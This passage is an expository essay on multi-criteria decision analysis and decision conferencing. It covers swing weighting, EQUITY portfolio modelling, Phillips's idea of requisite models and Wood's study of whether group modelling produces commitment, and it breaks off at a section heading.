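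In an invented example, car A has a crash rating of 89 and car B a rating of 88, but B has far more room. Scoring from 0 to 100 stretches that one-point difference over the whole scale, so A gets 100 for safety and B gets 0. For space, A gets 0 and B gets 100. A family that considers safety 70 per cent of the decision then gives A a total of 70 and B a total of 30, so it buys the car with far less room because of one rating point.

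To find swing weights, the facilitator asks the group to imagine an option that scores worst on every criterion, and to say which criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. That swing gets 100, and the group judges the other swings against it, considering both how big each difference is and how much they care about it. If the family thinks one more rating point is worth a tenth as much as the extra room, the weights are 10 and 100, or about 0.09 and 0.91 when scaled to sum to 1. Car B now wins by 91 to 9.

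When there are many criteria, the group arranges them in a tree and sets weights one branch at a time. Multiplying the weights down the tree gives each criterion its final weight. For example, if a branch carries 0.4 of the total weight and a criterion carries half the weight of that branch, the criterion's final weight is 0.2.

A swing weight holds only for the range over which people judged it. If the group drops the worst option or adds a better one, and the ends of the scale move, it has to judge the weight again. The weight can also be unsuitable for an option that falls outside the range. In the bowel cancer conference that Angelis and colleagues organised, participants set the zero for very severe side effects at 10 per cent of patients, roughly the rate without the new drugs, and set 100 at no patients. They gave the swing between those levels 23 per cent of the total weight. Aflibercept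 plus chemotherapy had a rate of 21 per cent, so it scored −117.9 and lost 27.4 points from its total. It came last, although its median survival of 13.5 months was the longest of the three. The participants had weighted an improvement from 10 per cent to none, but the formula applied that weight to a deterioration from 10 per cent to 21. Angelis and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation.

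### Judging in words

People may find it hard to say whether a swing deserves 60 or 70. MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique) lets them answer in words. Participants compare two options at a time and rate the difference in attractiveness as none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for scores that fit all the answers and points out contradictions. For example, a group that prefers A to B and B to C, and calls the difference between A and B strong, would contradict itself by calling the larger difference between A and C moderate.

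The same procedure produces weights if people compare swings instead of options. Angelis and colleagues used it for both scores and weights. Because different numbers can fit the same verbal answers, their facilitator also asked participants to compare the gaps between the suggested scores and adjust the scores where necessary.

The Government Analysis Function notes that methods of this kind can take longer and make the resulting numbers harder to explain. That is a drawback in a decision conference, where people are supposed to be able to follow the model. Avoiding numbers also doesn't remove the need for trade-offs. The students in Bremen also used MACBETH, and some of them still refused to weight the dimensions.

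### One budget, several areas

The formula described so far ranks rival options. A group dividing a budget needs to choose a portfolio, a set of options to fund together. For this, the LSE's EQUITY software uses an extended version of the same model.

The group first divides its spending into areas, such as departments, regions or product lines, and lists the options in each. On the screen every area becomes a tower of boxes. The group scores the options one area at a time, so 100 points for safety in one area may be worth much more than 100 points in another. Two sets of weights put everything on a common scale:

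- **Within-criterion weights** compare the areas on a single criterion. The facilitator might ask which would do more for safety, completing all the lighting projects or completing all the road projects.
- **Across-criteria weights** compare the criteria with each other, using swing weights as before.

The value of option i in area a is then

V(i) = Σⱼ W(j) × w(a, j) × s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the option's score within its area, w(a, j) is the within-criterion weight and W(j) is the across-criteria weight. Finally, the software divides each option's value by its cost and sorts the options by this ratio, with the best value for money first.

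Cost has no weight in this version, unlike in the shampoo group's first model. The Government Analysis Function recommends leaving money out of the weighting and comparing it with the total benefit at the end.

### A worked example

Rouwette and Franco explain the weights with the example of a municipality that can spend money on street lighting or road maintenance and cares about community safety and image. They don't give a full set of figures, so the ones here are invented. The lighting area has two projects, L1 and L2, and the road area has two, R1 and R2. On each criterion, a project's score is its percentage share of what its area could contribute, so the scores in each area add up to 100.

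The group thinks that the lighting projects together would do twice as much for safety as the road projects. The within-criterion weights for safety are therefore 1 for lighting and 0.5 for roads. For image they are 0.8 for lighting and 1 for roads. Comparing the two criteria, the group gives safety a weight of 1 and image 0.4. (These weights do not sum to 1, but only their proportions affect the order.) For L1, the calculation is

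60 × 1 × 1 + 30 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 60 + 9.6 = 69.6

The same calculation for each project gives the following table.

| Project | Cost | Safety score | Image score | Weighted safety | Weighted image | Value | Value ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60.0 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 3.48 |
| L2 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 40.0 | 22.4 | 62.4 | 1.25 |
| R1 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 1.83 |
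| R2 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 0.88 |

L2 has the second-highest value, but it is expensive and drops to third once cost comes in. The order is L1, R1, L2, R2.

The group can validly divide value by cost because zero stands for doing nothing, so each value measures the gain over doing nothing. The ratios can mislead when zero means something else. Angelis and colleagues calculated a cost per point of £394 for cetuximab, £638 for panitumumab and £2,046 for aflibercept plus chemotherapy. On some of their criteria, zero was the worst level on the scale, so a different choice of zero would have changed these figures. Cetuximab would still have come first because it had the highest score and the lowest cost.

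Buying the municipality's projects in order of their ratios gives these running totals:

| Projects funded | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 69.6 |
| L1, R1 | 50 | 124.6 |
| L1, R1, L2 | 100 | 187.0 |
| All four | 140 | 222.0 |

EQUITY plots cost along the bottom and benefit up the side. Four projects make 16 possible portfolios, including the empty one, and each is a point on the chart. The line through the portfolios in the table runs along the upper edge of the points and is called the efficient frontier. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens because the projects with the most benefit for their cost come first.

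### What the group sees in the picture

Suppose the municipality has 100 to spend and, as in previous years, gives 30 to the lighting department and 70 to roads. Lighting can afford only L1. Roads spends its whole allowance on R1 and R2. Neither department could do better with its share, and together they spend 90 for a value of 159.6. If they pooled the money, they could have L1, L2 and R1, which cost 100 and are worth 187, so the departments' separate best plans do not add up to the best plan for the municipality.

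On the chart, the departments' plan appears as a point below the frontier. The roads manager can see that the better portfolio leaves out R2, and which judgements put it last. The obvious one to challenge is the weight of 0.5 for road safety. To move R2 ahead of L2, the manager would have to persuade the others that the road projects matter almost as much for safety as the lighting projects do. This is a more specific question to discuss than whether roads deserve more money.

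Sensitivity analysis does the same for the other weights. Let k be the weight on image when safety has a weight of 1. L2 is then worth 40 + 56k and costs 50, while R2 is worth 15 + 50k and costs 40. Their value-to-cost ratios are equal when k is about 3.27, and below that the order of all four projects stays the same. People who would set k at 0.2 can therefore accept the same order as people who would set it at 2.

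Such a test is reassuring to the extent that it covers the weights people might reasonably choose. Angelis and colleagues call their ranking fairly robust because no change of 50 per cent or less in any one weight would alter it. But panitumumab would overtake cetuximab if the weight on the dosing schedule rose from 7 to 11.8 out of 100. That is a rise of 69 per cent, but it is less than five points, and people often disagree by that much. Angelis and colleagues also varied only one weight at a time, and several smaller changes together could have the same effect.

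### A real budget

Rouwette and Franco describe how a committee working to reduce teenage pregnancies in the London borough of Newham used EQUITY. Franco was one of the facilitators. Four people met in August 2006, with a list of 28 possible projects and the prospect of a large budget cut. They scored the projects on criteria that included the number of conceptions among 15- to 17-year-olds, the speed of the effect and how long it would last. They also estimated each project's probability of delivering its benefits in full. The model used a logarithm to convert this probability into a penalty, which is zero if full delivery is certain and grows as the probability falls.

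The group then picked a portfolio it might fund, and the software compared it with others on or near the frontier.

| Portfolio | Cost (£ thousand) | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own proposal | 412 | 490 | 1.19 |
| More benefit for slightly more money | 440 | 532 | 1.21 |
| Similar benefit for less money | 316 | 483 | 1.53 |
| Affordable after the expected cut | 253 | 434 | 1.72 |

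According to the model, the committee could save nearly a quarter of the money and keep almost 99 per cent of the benefit. The affordable portfolio was something of a shock because it left out the clinical services known as SHiNE, which were an important part of the committee's identity. Rouwette and Franco suspect that the committee had been choosing the projects with the largest benefits first and spending what was left on small ones, without comparing each project's benefit with its cost. The participants discussed the alternatives intensely and adjusted the model, though they had only about half an hour for this. The committee later decided to keep funding the SHiNE projects, partly with money from elsewhere.

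Wood quotes the company that sells EQUITY as claiming that moving from a group's own proposal to the better portfolio at similar cost improves effectiveness by 30 per cent on average. In Newham the corresponding step added 9 per cent to the benefit and 7 per cent to the cost. The benefit is a total of the group's own scores, so a portfolio chosen to do well on those scores will normally beat one chosen without the model, whether or not the scores are right. The 30 per cent therefore describes an improvement inside the model, and only later results could show how much of it was real.

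### Where the arithmetic can mislead

EQUITY's simple ranking assumes that the options do not depend on one another. Suppose L2 would light a junction that R1 will rebuild, so both projects would prevent some of the same accidents. If the overlap is worth 20 points, L2 adds only 42.4 once R1 is in place, and its ratio falls to 0.85, just below that of R2. The pooled plan is then worth 167 instead of 187. It costs 10 more than the departments' plan, but its advantage shrinks from 27.4 points to 7.4.

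*Multi-criteria analysis* recounts how the same problem arose on a much larger scale when the US Department of Energy chose sites to investigate for a nuclear waste store. Analysts had ranked five sites, and the department announced that it would investigate the first, third and fifth. Ralph Keeney, one of the analysts, was puzzled and looked for the best combination of three. This might not be the top three, because investigating two very similar sites at once would be wasteful. His new analysis still excluded the fifth site. The department's choice led to a congressional investigation and 46 lawsuits.

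A group can handle a few dependent options by combining them into one project or by entering alternative versions. When many options depend on one another, the group needs a method that compares whole portfolios.

Funding projects in order of their ratios gives the best result at budgets that just complete a project on the frontier. At budgets in between, it may leave money unused because the projects are indivisible. With a budget of 70, the municipality would fund L1 and R1, spending 50 for a value of 124.6, and could not afford either of the others. L1 and L2 together cost exactly 70 and are worth 132. The departments' plan is another example. It lies below the line, yet no other portfolio costing 90 or less is worth as much. Anyone can check all the combinations of four projects, but with dozens the group can try swaps on the screen or have a computer search for the best set.

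The numbers also look more exact than the judgements behind them. The municipality's best plan uses its whole budget of 100, so it would no longer fit if L2 cost 51 instead of 50. Very cheap projects are a particular hazard, because a low cost can give a very high ratio to a project that achieves little. The young parents' forum in Newham had a ratio of 35, more than twice that of any other project in the affordable portfolio.

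*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* contains an inconsistency that shows how much a ranking can depend on one score. In its example of sensitivity analysis, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5, and a modest change in the weights puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. These totals use a score of 80 for C on the first criterion, but an earlier table gives 40. With a score of 40, C would total 68.5 before the change and 75 after it, so A would lead both times.

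British government policy on public spending permits multi-criteria decision analysis only for narrowing a long list of options. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. These methods also have uncertain inputs, but they make officials look at the final choice in another way.

Sensitivity analysis can show which numbers deserve more work, but only for options already in the model. As De Reuck, Schmidenberg and Klass point out in a criticism reported by Wood, changing the weights will not reveal an option that a group member has kept to themselves.

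## When a model is good enough to act on

A group can always add another criterion to its model or try another weight, so it needs a way to know when to stop. Phillips's answer is the requisite model, one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. Form is the structure, such as the branches of a tree or the list of criteria, and content is what people put into it. Phillips introduced the idea in a case study, *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), and set out the theory in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984).

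### A board that had refused eleven times

The managing director of a medium-sized British manufacturer wanted to redesign its best-selling product, which brought in 70 per cent of revenue. The product had nearly killed a user, and he feared that the government would ban it. A safer design would pre-empt a ban but might lose sales to rival products based on microchips. The board had rejected the change 11 times in 11 months, and he asked Phillips how to speed up a decision.

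Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers separately and drew a decision tree. It started with the choice between the old and new designs and branched into uncertain events, such as when the microchip threat would appear. The managing director looked at it and remembered that an earlier product launch had run into trouble, so Phillips added a branch for a clear or troubled introduction. The finished tree had 50 paths and described the consequences over ten years on three attributes, although Phillips later quotes the results simply in pounds.

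The new product had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. A clear introduction had a probability of 0.6 and was worth £88.8 million, so a troubled one must have been worth £70.8 million (0.6 × 88.8 + 0.4 × 70.8 = 81.6). The new product would therefore have the higher expected value unless the probability of a clear introduction fell below about 0.36.

The directors disagreed about several of the probabilities and financial values, and they tried their own on a portable computer. They made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. This took three changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product without agreeing on the figures.

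### When to stop

In *A theory of requisite decision models*, participants keep working on the model because they are uneasy about its results, as they were at the shampoo conference. Trying different values in a sensitivity analysis can also give them new ideas about the problem, which Phillips calls intuitions. By his stopping rule, the model is requisite when no new intuitions arise. A passage from the 1982 paper, quoted by Humphreys and Wisudha, adds that everyone responsible for part of the decision must help develop the model. Otherwise a facilitator could reach the stopping point quickly by inviting people who think alike.

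The board's decision fits this rule only roughly. The directors stopped when they saw that none of their views would reverse the choice, and they could have reached that point while still having new ideas about the product. A group can check on the screen whether its disagreements would change a decision, but it is much harder to know whether anyone is about to think of something new.

Phillips later added a second test, that the accountable decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. He took it from Robb Wilmot of ICL. A few days after the conference on how to spend £200 million, Wilmot went to the LSE to question judgements his group had agreed on. He disliked the result of one change, went back to the original model and tried others. Then he told Phillips to close the computer because he now knew what to do, though Phillips never found out what he decided.

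These two tests can give different results. Wilmot felt ready to act after a session that, as far as Phillips's account shows, included none of his colleagues. They might have had more to say about the changes he was trying.

A group can also decide when to stop by considering what further work would cost. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, draws on nearly 20 years as a model builder and consultant. Like Phillips, he rejects absolute measures of adequacy and asks whether a model is good enough for a particular job and for the people who must use the results. In the approach he favours, returns diminish until better inputs are no longer worth paying for. A group following this rule could stop while people were still having ideas, if those ideas were unlikely to affect the choice. Unlike Phillips's rule, it would also require the group to continue when everyone was comfortable but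 a cheap test might expose an expensive mistake.

### How it differs from other models

A descriptive model is meant to match something that exists, such as how customers choose between brands, and people can check it by observation. A requisite model represents what its builders currently understand about their problem, including futures that may never happen. In Phillips's 2025 account, for example, the Westinghouse managers were modelling an elevator that nobody had yet built.

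An optimising model is supposed to identify the best option, which the user should then choose. The manufacturer's tree used the same expected-value arithmetic, but the directors did not have to accept the result. In a passage that Wood quotes, Phillips calls a requisite model "conditionally prescriptive" at best. People who accept the judgements in it have a reason to choose the option it ranks highest. A director who rejected one of the judgements could change it and see the effect on the result.

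Phillips says that requisite models are not satisficing models either, although the two terms sound close. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough when people lack the time or knowledge to find the best. A satisficing board might set minimum standards for safety and profit and take the first design that met them. Simon was describing a good-enough option, whereas Phillips is describing a good-enough model, and a group with a requisite model can still choose the option with the highest score.

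*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. This means choosing the option that would turn out acceptably under the widest range of conditions. The manufacturer's directors did something similar when they asked how much would have to go wrong before they regretted the new product. But they were testing whether it beat the old product, and both might have been unacceptable.

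### When results and gut feeling disagree

If a result surprises people and they decide that the model is wrong, they have usually found something they knew but had left out of it. The managing director's memory of the troubled launch is a small example. Phillips describes a larger one at a drug company that was dividing its budget among 12 projects. The portfolio that came out best surprised the project managers because it dropped five options from their current plan. They tried considering only financial value, but found that they would lose too many drugs for unmet medical needs. Considering only medical need would lose them too many chances to make money, and considering only future potential might have endangered the current share price. They returned to the balanced portfolio and adjusted it for practical constraints, having seen what they would give up under each simpler policy.

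Sometimes a participant's intuition changes. Pete Wilkinson, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, sat on the radioactive waste committee and had consistently said that he would never allow deep disposal. He argued that all rock is fissured, so radiation would inevitably reach the surface environment. In the model, deep disposal came out ahead with every stakeholder group's weights. It still did when the committee used the experts' pessimistic scores for it and their optimistic scores for the alternative. Wilkinson changed his mind, and when Phillips asked why, he replied, "Because all the other options are worse!" He could still believe that rock is fissured, but he had been judging deep disposal only by its own faults, and using the model, he compared them with the faults of the other options.

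In both cases, the mismatch made people explain what was bothering them in terms that others could question. People still have to work out whether to change the model or their minds. A manager who feels a score is too low may know something about the project or may just want the money, so the others have to ask for reasons.

### Why there might be no right answer

Phillips describes the model as a "tool for thinking" that does not provide "the right answer". The reasoning behind this, which runs through several of his papers, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

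1. In hard decisions, people partly construct their preferences while they are stating them.
2. For such decisions, there is no outside standard of the right answer.
3. The proper test of a model is therefore the settled judgement of the people who own the problem.

The idea of constructed preferences conflicts with the usual starting point of decision theory. The theory assumes that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, and Wood points out that "I don't know" is not an acceptable answer. Theorists use this assumption and a few other consistency rules, such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C, to prove that numbers for probability and value must exist. But Phillips observes that clients often come to him because their preferences are "ill formed or absent". They have too many alternatives, or their aims conflict, and they don't know which trade-offs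 to make.

He therefore uses the theory in reverse. The clients supply the numbers one at a time, and the arithmetic combines them into a consistent ranking. A director who cannot say whether he prefers a risky launch to a dying product may be able to estimate the likelihood and cost of trouble. But consistency is a limited achievement, because someone can reason consistently from a wildly wrong probability.

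In support of the second premise, Phillips argues in a 1988 paper, reprinted by Humphreys and Wisudha, that organisations often try to make their preferences objective by referring to an external standard, without realising that choosing the standard is itself a judgement. A company that discounts future profits at 12 per cent a year has decided how much it prefers money now to money later, even if it took the figure from a textbook.

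These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Without an outside standard, a group could still check whether its judgements are consistent, whether the decision stays the same when the assumptions change, or whether everyone had a fair hearing. Phillips would want all of these checks, but he has not shown that people's settled judgement should be the final test.

### Where facts provide a standard

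Most models combine values with predictions, and events can show that a prediction was wrong. The manufacturer's directors cannot learn from any record how much they should care about an injured customer, but they will eventually learn whether the government bans the product.

The European Medicines Agency's vaccine conference of 2009 depended heavily on such predictions. According to Phillips, the model gave an expected 216,500 deaths and serious illnesses if the agency approved the vaccines at the end of September, and 291,547 if it waited until the end of October. Waiting would have been justified only if the probability of a moderate pandemic, given the delay, was above 0.84, and nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic was milder than that of 1918. It would take a long series of the experts' forecasts, rather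 than this one outcome, to show that their probability was wrong. If the series showed that they usually overestimated the danger, their satisfaction with the model would not justify their forecasts.

Phillips's point about choosing a standard concerns preferences, so it does not answer this objection. *A theory of requisite decision models* offers a better answer, which is to check the model against a separate validation model that uses several criteria and can draw on scientific and clinical knowledge from outside the group. But Phillips calls the validation model requisite too, so somebody still has to decide when it is good enough.

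The radioactive waste committee separated facts from values by having outside experts score the options while stakeholders and members of the public weighted the criteria. When the experts could not agree on a score, the committee used the median and kept the high and low figures for sensitivity analysis. This answers much of the objection, though nobody could check the experts' judgements about the distant future at the time.

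### Comfort can mislead

Klass and Schmidenberg, whom Wood quotes, write that groups usually finish modelling when they are comfortable with the model and satisfied that it reflects their preferences, perspectives and values. At the end of a second long day, people may also run out of ideas because they are tired, or keep quiet because the managing director has made his view plain. A facilitator may find it hard to tell this kind of silence from satisfaction.

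The stopping point also seems to depend on the participants' seniority. In a study of 45 conferences, reported by Humphreys and Wisudha, Stuart Wooler found that after seeing the first results, senior executives restructured their models twice as often as general managers did. The general managers mostly kept the structure and changed scores or weights. Their first structures may have suited their problems better, but the LSE team suspected that these managers accepted their initial assumptions too readily, and suggested encouraging less senior managers to question theirs.

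An error that everyone shares is harder to deal with, because nobody feels uneasy about it. Schwartz and colleagues mention well-known examples from research on judgement. People judge how likely an event is by how typical it seems, and they take a vivid memory as a sign that something happens often. The managing director's memory of one bad launch led to a branch with a 40 per cent chance of trouble, which may have been a sensible estimate but could also have come from this kind of mistake.

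In his early research, Phillips found that people usually revise their probabilities less than they should under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. People who underreact to evidence may also stop having new intuitions too soon.

The manufacturer's case contains a slip of this sort. The managing director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million to ensure a clear introduction, the difference between £88.8 million for a clear introduction and £77.2 million for the old product. Phillips recalls answering yes. But the new product was already worth £81.6 million without the extra spending, so guaranteeing a clear introduction would add only £7.2 million. The managing director thought he could get close to certainty for less than half of the £11.6 million. Spending exactly half, £5.8 million, would pay only if it raised the probability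 of a clear introduction from 0.6 to more than about 0.92. Phillips repeats the larger figure in 2025, so apparently it has not made anyone uneasy. The slip does not affect the choice between the two products, so the model was good enough for that choice, but someone using it to set a launch budget would have needed to recheck it.

*A theory of requisite decision models* offers three safeguards: participants with varied views, good use of adversarial argument and a neutral specialist. These should help when people defer to a superior or when only some of them are mistaken. They do little about tiredness and cannot expose an error that everyone shares, including the specialist.

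Humphreys and Wisudha question the validity of the research on errors. Most experiments on biased judgement give people a fully structured problem, and in the LSE's interviews about the waste incinerator, starting with such a problem was one of the two openings that produced the least exploration. The 1984 paper had already called for a psychology of what people can do, and people might judge better when they help to structure the problem, as they do in a decision conference. This doubt about the experiments is reasonable, but the interviews measured how widely and deeply people explored the issues, and someone can explore an issue thoroughly and still be wrong. Experiments on the accuracy of group judgement are a more direct test.

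### Whose preferences the model contains

If people form their preferences during a meeting, those with the most influence there will help shape everyone else's. The manufacturer's managing director wanted the new product before he hired Phillips, and he guided his team towards agreement on the probabilities before the board saw the tree. A group that keeps revising a model until the result looks right may end up with figures that support what its most powerful member wanted from the start.

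The board had some protection against this, because its members had already refused the managing director 11 times and they tried their own assumptions on the computer. But they were testing a tree whose branches came from him, his managers and Phillips, and they saw it only when it was finished. In many decision conferences, most participants work for the person whose proposal they are examining, so they may be less willing than board members to enter a pessimistic number.

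De Reuck, Schmidenberg and Klass, whose criticism Wood reports, think that decision conferencing wrongly assumes that people will put aside their fears and prejudices for the good of the group. They also want more attention to whether the group's conclusion is likely to be right. Their remedy draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach a shared understanding by making claims that others can challenge. They propose that the members of a group commit themselves to certain conditions:

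- They accept the authority of the better argument.
- They treat each other with respect and are open to different opinions.
- Anyone may go on opposing the decision, even after the majority has endorsed it.
- Everyone nevertheless accepts "cabinet responsibility" for it, as ministers do for a government's policy.

These conditions deal with deference more directly than a neutral specialist can, because they give junior members a recognised right to disagree. They do not remove a manager's power over other people's careers, and a promise to follow the better argument does not settle who decides which argument is better. But cabinet responsibility lets the group act before everyone is comfortable with the model. For example, a finance manager who still thinks the launch is too risky could say so, lose the vote and still help to fund it.

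## Whether modelling together produces commitment

A finance manager who votes against a launch and then helps to fund it acts on a decision without agreeing with it. A production manager might do the reverse, voting for the launch and thinking it an excellent plan but never releasing the staff it needs. At the end of the meeting the finance manager would seem to be the obstacle, but three months later the production manager would be the one holding up the launch.

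Wood found that writers on decision conferencing used "agreement", "consensus" and "commitment" interchangeably, and that few explained why commitment mattered, beyond a vague idea that it helped implementation.

### What the words mean

Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, distinguishes two ways for a group to agree on an answer. It can aggregate, by calculating a result from members' weighted scores, or seek consensus, by talking until everyone accepts one score. Consensus may be shallower than it looks. In a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, participants saw the median of their individual scores before discussing them, and settled on that median for 31 of 35 options. Pape attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. The medians may also have been reasonable compromises, but agreeing on them did not commit anyone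 to act.

Alignment means that people's views or aims have moved closer together, whether or not they fully agree. Buy-in is weaker than commitment and means that a person has taken part constructively and accepts the result as partly their own.

Shared understanding, in the sense used at the LSE and Curtin, requires none of these. Wood quotes a critic who says that a group could, for example, share a deep understanding of how awful death is without this leading it to any particular plan.

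Wood defines commitment as how far a participant supports the group's decision, feels responsible for it and is willing to act on it. A finance manager might be willing to act on a launch decision without supporting it, while a production manager might support it but do nothing. A questionnaire that adds up the three parts could give both managers the same middling score.

Other writers rank compliance, doing what one has to, below commitment. Amason, whom Wood cites, argues that compliance is not enough to get a decision through the many connected details of operations. According to *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer*, this is because committed managers persevere when they meet obstacles and look for ways round them, and because a common understanding of why the group chose the plan helps them coordinate. Compliance may be enough for cancelling a contract, but it is less likely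 to get a new product through a year of unexpected trouble.

### Where an intention comes from

Rouwette and Vennix, in *Process and outcomes of modeling*, treat commitment as close to what psychologists call an intention, meaning how hard someone is willing to try. They study group model building, a related method in which clients help to build a model of how a system behaves over time. Their framework draws on the theory of planned behaviour, developed by the psychologist Icek Ajzen, in which an intention depends on three things:

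- the person's attitude to the action, or how good or bad they think it would be
- the subjective norm, which is whether people who matter to them want them to do it
- perceived control, which is whether they think they can do it

A researcher estimates an attitude by multiplying the value a person places on each consequence by how likely they think it is, then adding up the results. Rouwette and Vennix use the example of a human resources manager at a telecommunications company who is considering recruiting more staff. If she values extra innovation at 3 and sees a 40 per cent chance that recruitment would produce it, this contributes 1.2 to her attitude. If building a model persuades her that the chance is 80 per cent, the contribution doubles to 2.4.

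This can explain the two managers' behaviour. The finance manager has an unfavourable attitude but knows that the board expects him to cooperate. The production manager has a favourable attitude, but perhaps nobody is pressing her or she has no staff to spare. A decision model affects attitudes most directly, because it connects options with consequences that people value. Discussion among colleagues may also change the norm. Control depends largely on budgets and workloads outside the room.

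Rouwette and Vennix applied the framework to five group model-building projects and concluded that it could explain the method's effectiveness. Their evidence comes from a different kind of model, so it makes a similar process in decision conferences plausible but does not prove it.

### How a model is supposed to commit people

In a 1989 paper that Wood quotes, Phillips argues that the model leads to commitment mainly through ownership. Participants supply all the inputs and nobody imposes anything on them, so they accept the results and the plan that follows. The model also lets them keep their own opinions where these make no difference to the choice, as the directors did when they disagreed about the probabilities of a product launch.

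Other explanations in the literature depend less on a model. Some writers expect an obviously better option to win support on its merits, but an expert's report could also show that an option was better. Dobson draws on social psychology research to argue that people become more committed when they commit themselves publicly, explicitly, freely and in a way that is hard to reverse. A chair could ask for such a commitment at the end of any meeting. The conditions may also conflict. For example, a junior manager who publicly endorses a plan in front of the managing director may not be doing so freely.

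Dobson tried to study commitment in 1991 by interviewing 16 people from four decision conferences. In his pilot he asked interviewees whether they had been committed to implementing the action plan. He dropped the question because it drew little more than "yes", so he had to infer commitment from answers to other questions.

### Wood's study

Wood wanted organisations that had no previous contact with her or with Curtin, so she worked with clients of a British consulting firm. Seventy people from six public bodies filled in her questionnaire, and 68 of the replies were complete enough to use. She gives the number of conferences as seven in one chapter and six in another. All but one of the conferences used EQUITY to divide resources. She collected the replies within five months of each conference, except from one group, which answered within eight.

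Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Since the field had no tested measure of commitment, Wood adapted two from other research. One has nine statements about pursuing a goal, such as "Quite frankly, I don't care if we implement this outcome or not", where disagreement counts as commitment. The other has three statements about a choice, such as being sure the group made the right decision. People answered both sets twice, once for how they remembered feeling just after the conference and once for how they felt when responding. The answers within each set were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha between 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). A scale can produce consistent answers without measuring commitment, however. The three statements about the choice are mainly about confidence, and a person can be confident in a decision that somebody else will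 have to carry out.

Wood regarded the survey as secondary to her interviews with 24 people at two English councils.

| | Borough council | District council |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 290,000 | About 100,000 |
| Decision | How to cut social services spending by up to £10 million a year | How to divide £1.4 million among building and other capital projects |
| People interviewed | 7 councillors, 5 officers | 5 councillors, 7 officers |
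| Who was absent | Councillors, on the first day | Two of the four political groups |
| Commitment | Most not committed | All 12 committed to some degree |

(Officers are the professional staff who advise the elected councillors and carry out their decisions.)

She turned each interview into a cognitive map, a diagram with arrows from each idea to the ideas the speaker thought it led to. She then merged the maps for each council and used software to trace every route between ideas such as "computer modelling" and "committed to outcome".

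### From modelling to shared understanding

About 81 per cent of respondents agreed to some extent that their conference had produced a shared understanding, and 4 per cent disagreed, for an average rating of 5.57. Agreement averaged 5.44 for the statement that the modelling process creates a shared understanding, and 5.94 for the statement that it gave them insight into other participants' opinions.

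Wood's overall measure of the modelling correlated with shared understanding at 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is fairly strong, but several of the modelling questions were about whether it had helped people understand the issues or each other, and people who said yes to those would naturally also say they had reached an understanding.

In interviews, people at the borough council described 12 ways in which modelling led to shared understanding. The structure kept them on the main issues, and seeing the consequences of a choice on the screen made them question their views and explain them in more detail. But at least half the group felt rushed, and some thought that a number was hard to change once it was on the board. Two people said that scoring could become like a game.

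One participant at the district council said the modelling could have the opposite effect, because someone who does not follow it may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish and then understand even less of what comes next. A good facilitator can break this cycle. One councillor said that "the whole thing stands or falls by the facilitator", and participants at both councils thought the role crucial.

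Participants in the six case studies in *The contribution of socio-technical decision analysis to strategy development processes* rated the approach as more effective than their organisations' existing decision processes. But Schilling (2007) also found a weakness on the social side, in the exchange of information. He proposed bringing in outside expertise, which goes against the assumption that the people who own a problem already have the knowledge to solve it.

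This link looks reasonably sound, provided that "shared understanding" means people's impression that they share one. None of these studies checked whether the impression was accurate, for example by asking each participant to write down a colleague's position and having the colleague mark it. Wood suggests that a thorough debate might weaken people's sense of shared understanding by showing them how complicated the issue is. If so, a group with a stronger sense of shared understanding might have had a poorer discussion.

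### From shared understanding to commitment

Commitment was lower and much more uneven. These are the survey's averages:

| Measure | Just after the conference, as recalled | When answering |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the goal, nine statements | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| Commitment to the choice, three statements | 4.58 | 4.69 |
| "I felt personally committed to the outcomes" | 4.96 | 4.71 |

Only the choice measure rose in the months after the conference, although Wood comments that commitment was even higher by then. All the changes are tiny compared with the differences between respondents. When asked directly, 23 per cent disagreed that they had been personally committed just after the conference, and 27 per cent disagreed that they were committed at the time of the survey.

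Other answers suggest why. When surveyed, many people expected that the outcome would need revising (average 5.40), and they were less sure that implementing it at all was realistic. Asked about the theory in general, they agreed that shared understanding leads to commitment (5.51), but agreed less that group model building leads to plans that people will loyally implement (4.26).

Shared understanding correlated with commitment to the goal at 0.57 and with commitment to the choice at 0.58. Squaring these correlations gives about a third, which is the proportion of the variation in each kind of commitment that goes along with variation in shared understanding. The other two thirds remains to be explained by other factors.

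If modelling affected commitment to the goal only through shared understanding, the correlation between modelling and commitment should be roughly 0.62 × 0.57, or 0.35. It was 0.56, so people who thought well of the modelling were more committed than their sense of shared understanding would predict. Ownership of the model might explain the difference, or people who enjoyed the two days may have rated everything highly. Wood also measured shared understanding with a single question, and such a rough measure would make the direct link between modelling and commitment look stronger than it is.

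*An empirical investigation of shared understanding and commitment to action* (Wood, Pervan and Schmidenberg, 2001) had already reported some statistical support for the premise and signs of other factors. The interviews reveal some of these factors.

### A council that understood and held back

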